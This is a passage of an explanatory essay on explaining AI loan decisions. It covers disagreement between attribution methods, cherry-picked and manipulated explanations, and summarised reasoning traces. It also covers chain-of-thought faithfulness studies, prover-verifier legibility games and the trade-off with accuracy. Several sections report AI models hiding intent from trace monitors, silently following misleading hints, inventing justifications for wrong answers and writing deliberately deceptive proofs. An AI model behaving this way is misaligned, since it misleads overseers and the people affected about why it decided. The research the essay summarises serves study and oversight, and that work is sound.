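If one explanation method's top four features are income, debt, postcode and age, and another's are income, debt, savings and job, they share two of the four, so their agreement is 0.5. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed. They showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

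Methods that list the most important features tend to agree less when the lists are shorter. Two methods that rank 20 features at random will share, on average, a tenth of their top two but all of their top 20. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found this pattern in language models, where agreement generally rose as the lists approached the length of the sentence.

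*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared LIME with SHAP on a credit-risk system. SHAP divides the system's output among the features by averaging over many combinations of them. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features overall but ranked them differently, and home ownership, which LIME ranked first, was eleventh for SHAP. The system passes the top four features to a language model, which writes the explanation. If an applicant's own rankings resembled the overall ones, an explanation based on LIME would open with home ownership, which one based on SHAP would leave out.

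Some researchers think the word "disagreement" is misleading here. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) attributes most of the disagreement to differences in how the methods measure an effect, not to some explanations being worse than others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that methods with different comparison cases compute different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. This seems right, but it doesn't help an applicant much, because a bank that writes "your main problem was your debt" rarely mentions which quantity it computed.

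The methods sometimes agree. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports that LIME and SHAP picked the same top three features in 91.4% of 500 suspicious cases in a cloud security system. Most exceptions were cases where two features had almost equal weight. Short lists are probably fairly safe when a few features clearly matter most, and much less safe when many features matter about equally.

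Even with a single explanation method, the reasons can depend on which model the bank happened to choose. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of these pairs, the models differed on at least one of their top three features, and in 8.0% they had none in common. With census data, a person's sex sometimes appeared in the top three for one model but not for another, so an audit of the explanations would have flagged only one of them. In these cases, each explanation could still be faithful to its own model.

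### Choosing the most flattering explanation

Several short explanations of the same decision can be valid, so whoever writes the explanation can choose among them. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that explanations which highlight a few features give decision makers unchecked power. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), ten counterfactual algorithms produced widely different explanations for one case from an Australian credit dataset.

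*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an auditor could detect a cherry-picked explanation, defined as one that isn't the best under the provider's own rule for ranking explanations. In one example, a lender's system refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. She would have got the loan if she were a man earning €28,000, or if she were 31 and earned €26,000 in a permanent job. If the lender's rule is to change as few facts as possible, it should report the first explanation, which changes two facts instead of three and reveals the role of gender.

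But the lender can look at all the options before announcing its rule. If it measures the total size of the changes on a common scale, the version without gender has the smaller total, 1.025 compared with 1.044. Both rules are standard, and the letter contains no false statements.

Hinns and colleagues then tried this with census data and a program called DiCE, which changes a person's record at random until the output changes. They imagined a provider who secretly avoids any explanation that mentions sex, relationship or marital status, and an auditor who has the provider's code. When the provider claimed to choose explanations by the total size of the changes, the auditor could see that some weren't the best available. When the provider claimed to choose by the number of changes, nothing looked wrong in the first ten cases, and only 8 of the first 100 exposed the provider.

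An auditor with less access has an even harder job. Hinns and colleagues ran the program with and without the secret restriction, using many random starting points, and compared the average number of changes over 500 cases. The restricted version needed fewer changes in 25 of 100 comparisons, so chance variation between runs was large enough to hide the manipulation. Their program searches loosely, and a stricter one would leave less room to hide it. They conclude that providers should have to set their procedure in advance and make it reproducible, because manipulation is so hard to detect later.

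A provider can go further and replace a feature in the explanation with others that correlate with it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They made it use race and gender, which the law students in their study had all said it should ignore. They then wrote three sets of simple rules to explain the model, each of which matched its output in 97% to 99% of cases.

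Researchers asked 41 law students whether they would trust a model enough to deploy it, showing each student either the model's real rules or one of three explanations. Only 9.1% of those who saw the real rules, which used race and gender, said yes. When the explanation left out race and gender, 70% said yes. When it also added two features that the students considered relevant, previous time in jail and missed court dates, 88% did. When the explanation added these features but kept race and gender, only 10% did. About ten people saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is very large.

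Lakkaraju and Bastani call the 97% to 99% match "fidelity", and the experiment shows why agreement on outputs is too weak a measure of it. Suppose that in a bank's data everyone in one postcode belongs to one ethnic group, and nobody outside that postcode does. If the model uses ethnicity and the explanation is based only on the postcode, the two will agree in every case, even though the model never used the postcode.

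A dishonest developer can also build a model that misleads the explanation method. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered files, many of which look unlike any real applicant's. The developer can make the model discriminate on realistic files but not on the unrealistic ones, so that the explanation points to a harmless feature. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) recreated this attack and tested a measure of explanation quality called AXE, which always scored the correct explanation above the doctored ones. Detection in general looks harder. A survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes attacks that shift an explanation's emphasis away from protected features, and reports a proof that detecting such manipulation is NP-hard under certain assumptions.

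Letting people ask their own questions may protect them better than a fixed explanation does. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six more law students a tool for exploring the bail model, which let them ask, for instance, how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The group was tiny, but this is close to the 9.1% who trusted the model among students who had seen its real rules.

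## Summaries of a language model's reasoning

If the bank uses a language model, a program can produce a short explanation by summarising the model's reasoning trace instead of ranking the facts in the file. But information about the model's computation can be lost when the model writes the trace, and again when the model writes its final answer or a separate program summarises the trace.

Suppose the applicant's postcode makes the model more likely to recommend refusal, but the trace never mentions it. The trace does mention that the applicant says she has paid off her £12,000 debt, but that the file contains no receipt, so the model will treat the debt as unpaid. The summary reads: "I reviewed her income, debts and payment history, and the risk is too high." It omits both the postcode and the assumption about the debt. An employee with the full trace could spot the assumption and ask the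 applicant for a receipt. But reading the trace wouldn't reveal the postcode's effect. To detect it, someone would have to change the postcode in the file and run the model again.

### What the companies show

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the full reasoning traces of their main commercial models and offer summaries instead. Their documentation is written for developers, such as a bank's engineers, who decide what their own users see.

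OpenAI's current guide, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, states that the company does not expose the raw reasoning. Developers can ask for a summary, which comes from what the guide calls a "summarizer". Otherwise, they get only the answer. In the guide's example, the model answers in six words that Paris is the capital of France, and the summary of its reasoning is more than seventy words long. The summary is in the first person and mentions possibly adding a hint of the city's charm.

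Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, is clearer that one model does the reasoning and a different one writes the summary. No setting returns the raw trace, and on newer models even the summary is off by default. Developers receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they can't read but send back with later messages so that the model can continue from it. Some models may refuse if a user asks them to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. Anthropic used to give more access. An earlier version of its documentation told developers that Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, and that they could contact the sales team if they needed the same from Claude 4 models.

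Google's guide, which covers Gemini 3.8 Flash, describes a similar arrangement. Developers get only a summary, which they have to request. All three companies charge for the whole trace, including the parts developers never see.

The companies give few reasons for hiding the trace. Google's guide gives none, and Anthropic's stated reason is "preventing misuse". One obvious possible reason is to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a stronger model's output. OpenAI does not directly give this as its reason for hiding the trace, but it does give it for a related rule, under which its system discards stored reasoning if a developer switches to another model family or organisation mid-conversation.

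Safety research suggests another reason to show customers summaries instead of the original traces. OpenAI found that its reasoning models often state plainly in their traces that they are about to cheat on a task, and that a second model can catch this by reading the traces. But if developers train a model too strongly on what its trace contains, it can learn to hide its intent and keep misbehaving. A company that wants informative traces should therefore leave them fairly unpolished, but it may not want customers to read them. A summary lets it show customers something presentable without training the trace to look good. This is a good argument for having summaries, but it doesn't justify keeping the original from an auditor.

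OpenAI couldn't keep the reasoning trace of its open-weight model gpt-oss secret, because anyone can download the model's parameters and run it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks services that run the model to return the raw trace by default, but says that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for now. Outsiders who want to compare traces with answers therefore have to rely mostly on open-weight models.

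### From the computation to the trace

It is hard to tell whether a trace is faithful, because nobody has a complete account of the computation to compare it with. Researchers instead plant an influence, such as a hint, and check whether the trace mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer.

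Four of the hints were claims about the wrong answer: that a Stanford professor favoured it, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, that an automated grader would mark it correct, or that someone had found it through unauthorised access to the answer key. A fifth hint put the wrong answer in a tag labelled as the answer key. The sixth had no text and moved the wrong answer to the top of the list.

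If a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the hint very probably caused the change, so a faithful trace should mention it. Young used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether each trace depended on the hint. Excluding the hint without text, it classified 69.7% of 10,276 traces as doing so. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered a lot. Traces acknowledged the unauthorised answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9% and the model's supposed earlier answer only 35.5%.

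These rates depend on how strictly one judges the traces. Young also used a program that searched for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. This method rated 82.6% of the same traces as faithful. The two methods disagreed most about traces involving the professor's opinion, 97.3% of which the phrase search and panel rated as faithful. This is probably because the search counted any mention of the opinion, whereas Sonnet had to decide whether the model's reasoning depended on it. A trace can include the professor's preference for B and a long discussion of the chemistry without any statement that the professor's opinion determined the answer.

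Young's test partly replicated an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged such hints only 39% of the time, compared with 74.8% in Young's test. Young suggests that the rates differ because his hints were more explicit, his judge applied a broader definition, and the model may have changed in the meantime. It would be unwise to quote any of these figures as the fidelity of traces in general, also because planted hints are unusually easy to name, unlike the influence of a postcode that the model has learned from millions of documents.

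Incomplete traces can still be very useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading traces for signs of misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

### From the trace to the answer

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a second study of the same experiment, compares the trace with the final answer. It covers 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint, this time including the hint without text. For each kind of hint, Young made a short list of keywords, such as "professor", "expert" and "authority", and searched for them separately in the trace and the answer.

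| Where the keywords appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In both the trace and the answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Only in the trace | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 48 | 0.5% |
| In neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

By this measure, the model lost much more information between the trace and the answer than before the trace. About 12% of traces contained no keyword, but when a trace did contain one, the answer left it out 63% of the time. Answers almost never contained a keyword when the trace had none, so someone who had read the trace would have learned very little more about the hint from the answer.

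The share of cases with keywords only in the trace varied widely by model. It was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1, but above 80% for five of the 12 models, with Step-3.5-Flash highest at 94.7%. GPT-OSS-120B's answers contained no keywords in 819 cases. The kind of hint mattered here too. Models were fairly open about following the professor, whom both the trace and the answer mentioned in 58.8% of cases. But when the hint was the model's own supposed earlier answer, 72.2% of cases had keywords only in the trace.

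Young also read more than 60 cases closely, and they show that the 55.4% covers quite different kinds of omission. In one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned correctly from the shape of the right bronchus that the answer was A. The model then noted in its trace that the answer key had C, and it settled on C. Its final answer was just the letter "C". Most omissions by the models with the largest gaps were like this one. A bare letter leaves out all of the reasoning, including the hint, but the instructions had asked the models only to select one answer, so it seems a bit harsh to call this concealment.

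Other answers were misleading. One question concerned diabetes and urinary catheters, and the hint pointed to D. DeepSeek-R1's trace contained medical reasons for choosing B, but its answer defended D by arguing that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to build up on a catheter. According to Young, this argument appeared nowhere in the trace. This is worse than giving only a letter because it gives the reader a plausible reason to believe a wrong answer. In another case, Step-3.5-Flash attributed its choice to "the given information", a vague phrase for an answer key that someone had supposedly obtained without permission.

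Young suspects the gap comes from training that rewards only correct final answers, whether or not they match the trace. The study does not test this.

Keyword matching is a crude measure that can count too little or too much. Young calls it conservative because it misses paraphrases such as "the given information". But the list for the earlier-answer hint includes the word "consistent", so a trace that called a result "consistent with the data" would count as acknowledging the hint. The lists for other hints include "source", "pattern" and "evaluation". False matches are more likely in a trace of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than in a one-letter answer, which could make the gap look larger than it is. About 6.5% of the outputs also reached a length limit, which may have cut off some answers. Young estimates that this changed the overall figure by at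 most about three percentage points.

The study tested final answers, which the models gave without being asked how they had reached them, so its percentages don't apply to the summaries that companies display. A summariser is meant to report what is in the trace, so it would probably preserve more than a final answer of just "C" does. It could still omit a single sentence about an answer key from a trace of several thousand tokens. Researchers could measure this by running a summariser on the traces of open-weight models and checking how often the summaries still mention the hint. They can't do the same for the companies' main models without access to the traces.

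### Finding the steps that matter

Knowing which parts of a trace affected the answer would help a summariser choose what to keep. Bogdan and colleagues looked for influential steps by replacing them in their 2025 work on "thought anchors". The model writes a different sentence in place of the original and continues to a final answer, and the researchers repeat this many times. Suppose the bank's model recommends refusal in 90 of 100 runs that include the sentence about the unpaid debt, but in only 40 of 100 runs that replace it. That sentence has a large effect on the recommendation. If the figure stays at 90 after the model replaces a sentence about payslips, a summary can probably omit the payslips.

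Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, instead delete steps to find a small set that passes two tests. The model must reach the correct answer in at least four of five attempts when given only those steps, and it must be fairly likely to write those steps itself. Without the second test, the shortest set would usually be a sentence that states the answer, such as "The answer is 12". The result resembles a sufficient reason that allows some uncertainty, but it consists of reasoning steps rather than facts about an applicant.

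Their program ranks the steps, tries deleting the least important first, and keeps each deletion if the remaining steps still pass both tests. They compared three rankings on mathematics problems from two collections, using five models. The first used the model's internals to measure how sensitive the later steps were to each earlier one. For the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the steps by reading the text. The third was random. The ranking from the internals left between 18% and 31% of the steps, and Gemini's left between 31% and 43%. The random order did better than Gemini's ranking in all ten comparisons, but worse than the ranking from the internals in nine. It may have had an advantage because the program tried deleting every step in the random order, while the other two methods first set some steps aside.

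Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, reveal which steps are important. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from the activations for one step whether that step was removable. The probe was right at least 80% of the time, even though it had no information about later steps. Gemini, given the same steps as text, was right at most 60% of the time, on a test where guessing would give 50%.

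The probe did better than Gemini partly because it had seen labelled examples and Gemini had not. Other classifiers trained on the text did better than Gemini but worse than the probe. The labels came from the ranking based on the model's internals, which could also have favoured the probe, so the researchers repeated the test with other labels.

These results suggest that a summariser may be poor at recognising which steps the answer depended on if it only reads the trace. The company running the model has access to the activations, so it could use a probe to mark the important steps and tell the summariser to include them. This seems worth trying. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that monitoring a small core of steps may be better than monitoring the full trace.

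But the steps a model needs to reach an answer aren't always the ones a reader needs to check it. The study covered only mathematics problems that the models solved correctly, and readers most need help when the answer is wrong. The program also discards any step that gives away the answer by itself, which is sensible when the aim is to find real reasoning. In the anatomy example, though, this would discard the most important sentence in the trace, the remark that the answer key had C. Replacing that sentence might reveal its influence, unless the model mentioned the answer key again a few lines later. The program might also treat doubts and rejected alternatives as removable, but a bank employee would want to know that the model had almost recommended approval.

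Better selection also can't recover information that the reasoning trace left out. For example, a summary made from the most important sentences still can't include a postcode that the trace never mentioned.

### An interface or a record

The case for summaries is mainly practical. OpenAI says its models' reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and few people would read the longer traces. Google recommends its summaries for debugging, because developers who get an unexpected answer can see how the model broke down the task and then correct it. Suppose a summary suggests that the bank's model mistook a monthly salary for an annual one. The engineer can test this by labeling the salary clearly and running the file again, so she doesn't have to take the summary on trust. If the recommendation changes, the summary was useful, even if it left out most of the trace.

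A summary can mislead because it looks like a record of the model's thoughts. OpenAI's sample summary is in the first person and the present tense, as if the model were thinking aloud. Anthropic's samples also use "I", although a different model writes the summary. Anthropic tells developers that summarisation preserves the key ideas of the reasoning, but it gives no figure for how often this is true, and developers can't check because they never see the original. A bank employee could easily read "I reviewed her income, debts and payment history" as a log and conclude that nothing else influenced the model.

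Summaries can also be missing. On OpenAI's developer forum, JD42 reported in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* that one type of summary had started to come back empty. Google's Japanese-language guide *Gemini の思考* states that developers' code must always be able to handle an empty or absent summary. Missing summaries are a minor nuisance for someone debugging a program but a serious problem for an auditor who wants to examine last year's refusals.

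Both views are right about different uses. A summary is a reasonable interface for someone who can test it against the file or by running the model again, and the user studies of traces and summaries bear on how well people do this. It is weak evidence of why the model reached a particular decision, because the trace may leave out some of the reasons and the summary may leave out more. Clear labels would help, such as a note that another model wrote the summary from a longer trace, as would keeping the trace for people with a right to inspect it. A bank that uses Claude today could store the encrypted reasoning behind every refusal, but neither its employees nor its auditors could read it.

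## Whether explaining makes the model less accurate

A bank that wants to give short reasons for its loan decisions has three options, each with a different effect on model accuracy. It can replace its system with one simple enough to describe in a few lines. It can keep a language model but train it to write reasoning that people can check. Or it can leave the model's reasoning unchanged and have a separate program write the explanation afterwards.

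### Using a simpler model

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) says she thinks a model simple enough for people to follow often predicts at least as well as a complicated one on structured data, such as a loan file in which every column has a clear meaning. Engineers have long assumed that simpler models predict less well, but she calls it a myth that this is always so.

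One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, which needs more than 130 inputs. A program called CORELS found a short list of rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules and COMPAS had similar error rates. Needing so many inputs also makes data-entry mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

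COMPAS is fairly weak evidence about complicated models, though. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand, and that it is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that is closer to the loan case. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on FICO's data, and her own team won a prize with an additive model. Such a model gives each feature its own points and adds them up, as in Maya's loan score, but the points can follow a curve. For instance, the risk can fall with age and then level off, which a purely linear model can't represent.

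Simplicity can even improve accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But because the team could read their models, they noticed errors in the data and false assumptions about it. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

A developer can also decide in advance how much accuracy to give up. CORELS and similar programs look for the model that minimises

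share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × size of the model

If size is the number of rules and λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it corrects at least one more case in every hundred. This search is computationally hard, so keeping the model simple also takes more computing time. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very small models took significantly longer to train. They compared these methods only with one another, so their results don't show how much accuracy any of them loses relative to a black box.

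### Why a simple model might be good enough

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that, for many datasets, a great many different models are almost equally accurate. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. If the set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves this under certain assumptions, mainly that simple models can closely approximate complicated ones, so that any large enough cluster of good complicated models contains a simple one.

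The argument also depends on there being many good models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives a reason to expect this when outcomes are noisy, meaning that the facts in the data don't settle them. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files, but one later loses her job and defaults. No model could have distinguished them. A very flexible model will fit such accidents in the past data and then do worse on new applicants, so analysts tend to switch to a simpler type of model. A larger share of these simpler models come close to the best achievable accuracy, which makes it more likely that an even simpler one does too.

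*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes two situations in which the trade-off returns. In the first, there is no noise and a complicated rule fixes the outcome exactly. In the second, the simple model has to imitate a particular complicated model that somebody has already chosen. The second situation matters a lot for short explanations. A bank may well find a simple model if any accurate one will do, but if it has already bought a black box and wants a simple description of it, it will probably have to accept a worse fit.

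Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits her claim to noisy problems. She grants that enormously complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language, but she regards these as problems without noise, because a picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair. On many noisy problems, she writes, such networks have made no noticeable progress "because they can't".

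### Newer results on loans

Loan default is noisy, and complicated models have recently made at least a little progress in predicting it. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. The best was TabPFN-3, a large network that its developers train in advance on many other tables. It takes the bank's past cases as input and predicts new ones without further training.

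The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as a higher risk than a randomly chosen one who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5. TabPFN-3 averaged 0.764. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, averaged 0.750, and logistic regression, the traditional linear model in banking, averaged 0.715. TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets. With cut-offs that balanced catching defaulters against false alarms, TabPFN-3 was right about 72.7% of the time and logistic regression 66.7%, which is a large difference for a lender.

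The simple model did better on one measure, the average default rate. TabPFN-3 underestimated it on every dataset, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by only 0.08. A bank can correct an error like this after training, as Baesens and colleagues point out, so it is probably not a strong reason to prefer logistic regression.

A better reply for Rudin is that logistic regression is simpler than an interpretable model needs to be. The benchmark included no modern additive model like the one that won the FICO prize. TabArena, a broader leaderboard, does include one, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a separate curve for each feature and can add a few for pairs of features. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on another tabular model, lists Elo ratings for 99 methods across 51 datasets. The gap between two Elo ratings gives the chance that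 one method beats the other on a dataset.

| Method | Elo rating | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 988 | 18% |
| EBM | 1,254 | – |
| CatBoost | 1,400 | 70% |
| Kumo-Tabular, the top-rated method | 1,957 | 98% |

The EBM is clearly better than a linear model and not very far behind CatBoost, whose family of methods was until recently the standard choice for such data. This fits what Rudin wrote in 2018. But the newest networks would beat the EBM on nearly every dataset, so the claim that simple models are just as accurate now looks too strong. However, Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, not by how much, and a bank might gladly accept accuracy half a percentage point lower on every dataset in exchange for a model it can print on one page.

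The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies greatly between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores from 0 to 1 that average a model's performance over the possible answers. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.716. On another, they scored 0.476 and 0.942. A single decision tree reached 0.844 on the second dataset, so most of the gap came from using a linear model, but a gap of about 0.1 remained. A bank therefore can't use a general figure to predict how much accuracy it would lose with a simpler model. It has to train both kinds of model on its own data and compare them. Rudin proposed in 2018 that organisations introducing a black box should have to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives, which would require them to make this comparison.

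In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) tried to make the new networks easier to inspect by replacing the last step, so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. On 55 datasets, the altered networks performed about as well as existing ones. An employee could see that the refusal was based mainly on, say, thirty earlier borrowers, most of whom defaulted, but not why the network treats them as similar to the applicant, because the earlier steps are as opaque as before.

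A transparent model doesn't automatically give short reasons. An additive model with eighty features is easy to inspect one curve at a time, but the bank still has to choose which of the eighty to mention in its letter. The advantage is that an auditor can compare the letter with the actual model and see which features it left out.

### Training a model to show its work

Developers can train a language model to write solutions that others can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family solely to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution got slower and made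 more mistakes.

They then tried a prover-verifier game. The prover is a large language model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a much smaller model that scores how convincing each solution is. In the main experiment, training the verifier took a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover. The prover is instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. In both roles it should write solutions that the verifier accepts, but the helpful prover's solutions should be correct and the sneaky prover's incorrect. Each round has three steps.

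1. The researchers collect correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers from the provers of earlier rounds, and train a fresh verifier to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. They train a fresh prover in both roles by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.
3. They add the new prover's solutions, including the sneaky ones that fooled the verifier, to the training data for the next verifier.

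The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for other attempts at the same problem. If a solution scores 0.8 above average, the helpful prover gains 0.8 if it is correct and loses 0.8 if it is wrong. The reverse is true for the sneaky prover. In either role, the prover loses 1 point for any solution with a below-average score, so it has to be convincing in both.

Ideally, the helpful prover would always be right and the verifier would always accept its solutions (completeness). The verifier would also reject every wrong solution, however cleverly the sneaky prover wrote it (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the game has the kind of equilibrium they want exactly when both properties are achievable. Real language models only approximate this, and how well the training works depends on the verifier's size relative to the prover's.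 A verifier as large as the prover never became harder to fool, and one ten thousand times smaller made the training unstable.

With a suitable verifier, the game worked fairly well. Sneaky provers needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately, although the training involved no people. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the model before training, and many more were correct.

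The model trained to give solutions that others can check was still less accurate than the model trained only for right answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of about 60% and 80%, respectively, and calls this loss the legibility tax. A loss of 20 percentage points is very large here, since it doubles the number of wrong answers.

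Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated the loss of accuracy. They could have stopped the accuracy-only training earlier, while the model's solutions were still readable, but knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. The prover's solution was also both the working that led it to an answer and the proof it showed to the verifier, so any pressure to make the proof clear also restricted the working. And they used a single dataset of fairly easy problems, so the loss on harder problems could be higher or lower.

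### Shorter and clearer reasoning traces

The reasoning that helps a model most can be the hardest for people to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small language models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time. They trained copies of each model on different kinds of reasoning: the raw traces of DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those traces in under 100 words, explanations that another model wrote afterwards, and correct step-by-step traces that a simple program produced from the relevant facts.

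Training on the raw traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. The program's correct traces gave some of the lowest accuracy, along with deliberately incorrect ones, and the summaries and explanations came in between. For each kind of reasoning, a separate group of 25 people rated how well they understood it on a scale from 1 to 5. The order was nearly reversed, with raw traces scoring 3.46, explanations 4.27, summaries 4.55 and the program's traces 4.56.

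The study asked people to rate how clear the reasoning seemed, but didn't test whether they could find mistakes in it. It also measured how useful each text was as training material, which isn't quite the same as asking a finished model to be brief. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a model will reason better if its reasoning is easier to read. A developer who trains a model on hundred-word summaries because customers like them may end up with a less accurate model.

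A limit on length can reduce accuracy more directly. In the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, the model trained only for right answers suddenly became much less accurate late in training, because its solutions had grown so long that they reached the maximum length. It is hard to say how much a sensible limit would reduce accuracy, since this model was solving each problem several times over and had presumably never learned to keep its solutions within a limit. A model that had learned to do so might lose much less accuracy.

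### Explaining afterwards

If the problem is that one text has to serve both the model and the user, one solution is to use two texts. Bhambri and colleagues recommend using reasoning traces only to improve the model and writing explanations for users separately. Kirchner and colleagues had earlier suggested using a second model to turn the first one's rough working into a readable proof. They added that training the working itself to look good might teach a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI found the same danger when it trained models on the content of their traces.

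Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver only to get right answers, then froze it so later training could not make it worse. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution. The game now has two kinds of translator. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing. The sneaky translator also receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a wrong one. A small verifier learns to distinguish solutions with right answers from those with wrong ones.

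| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the joint method | 22.3% |

The translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the training penalises a translator for changing the answer, and one that copied the solver's text would have been just as accurate as the solver. It matters more whether the new text is easier to check, and there is little evidence that it is. Kim and Lee observe that the translations became shorter and better organised, but they didn't test them on people.

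The comparison with the joint method probably also makes the translator look better than it is. Kim and Lee's joint prover lost about 35 percentage points, compared with about 20 in the original experiment. It had to write its proof without reasoning first, which they acknowledge may be another main cause of its low score. The models were also small and old. The solver and translator came from Llama 2, released in 2023, and the problems were school arithmetic that current models find easy. But the basic idea doesn't depend on model size, and AI companies divide the work in a similar way when they display summaries.

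The solver got 43% of the test problems wrong, and the translator had to keep each wrong answer and explain it clearly. Kim and Lee adjusted the reward to penalize translations that make a wrong answer unusually convincing. Without tests on people, it is hard to know whether this is enough, or whether a neat proof of a wrong answer would fool more readers than the solver's messy original.

Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it ends with the same answer as the solver's solution. This tests only whether the outputs agree, which the bail experiment showed to be much weaker than fidelity. Suppose a problem asks how many pens are left if someone buys three boxes of four and gives away five, and the solver reaches 7 by making two mistakes that cancel out. The translator writes that 3 × 4 = 12 and 12 − 5 = 7. This translation counts as faithful and is a valid proof of the answer, but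 it is a false account of how the solver reached it.

In mathematics it hardly matters whether the explanation matches the model's reasoning, because a reader can check the proof without knowing how it was produced. Kirchner and colleagues likewise distinguish a legible solution, which lets people verify the answer, from the reasoning that produced it. A loan refusal has no such proof. If the applicant's postcode was the reason for the refusal but the translator writes a clear letter about her income and debts, the translator still gets full marks because both texts end in "refuse". The game also needs problems with known answers, and a bank never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

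A bank that used a translator would therefore need a separate test of what the translator reports. It could replace steps in the trace or change facts in the file, see which changes alter the recommendation, and check whether the original letter mentioned those steps or facts.

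## What an explanation costs the person who reads it

Checking a short explanation of a refused loan can take a bank employee far longer than reading it. She may have to open the file, find the debt the explanation mentions and phone the lender.

### Cognitive load and how researchers measure it

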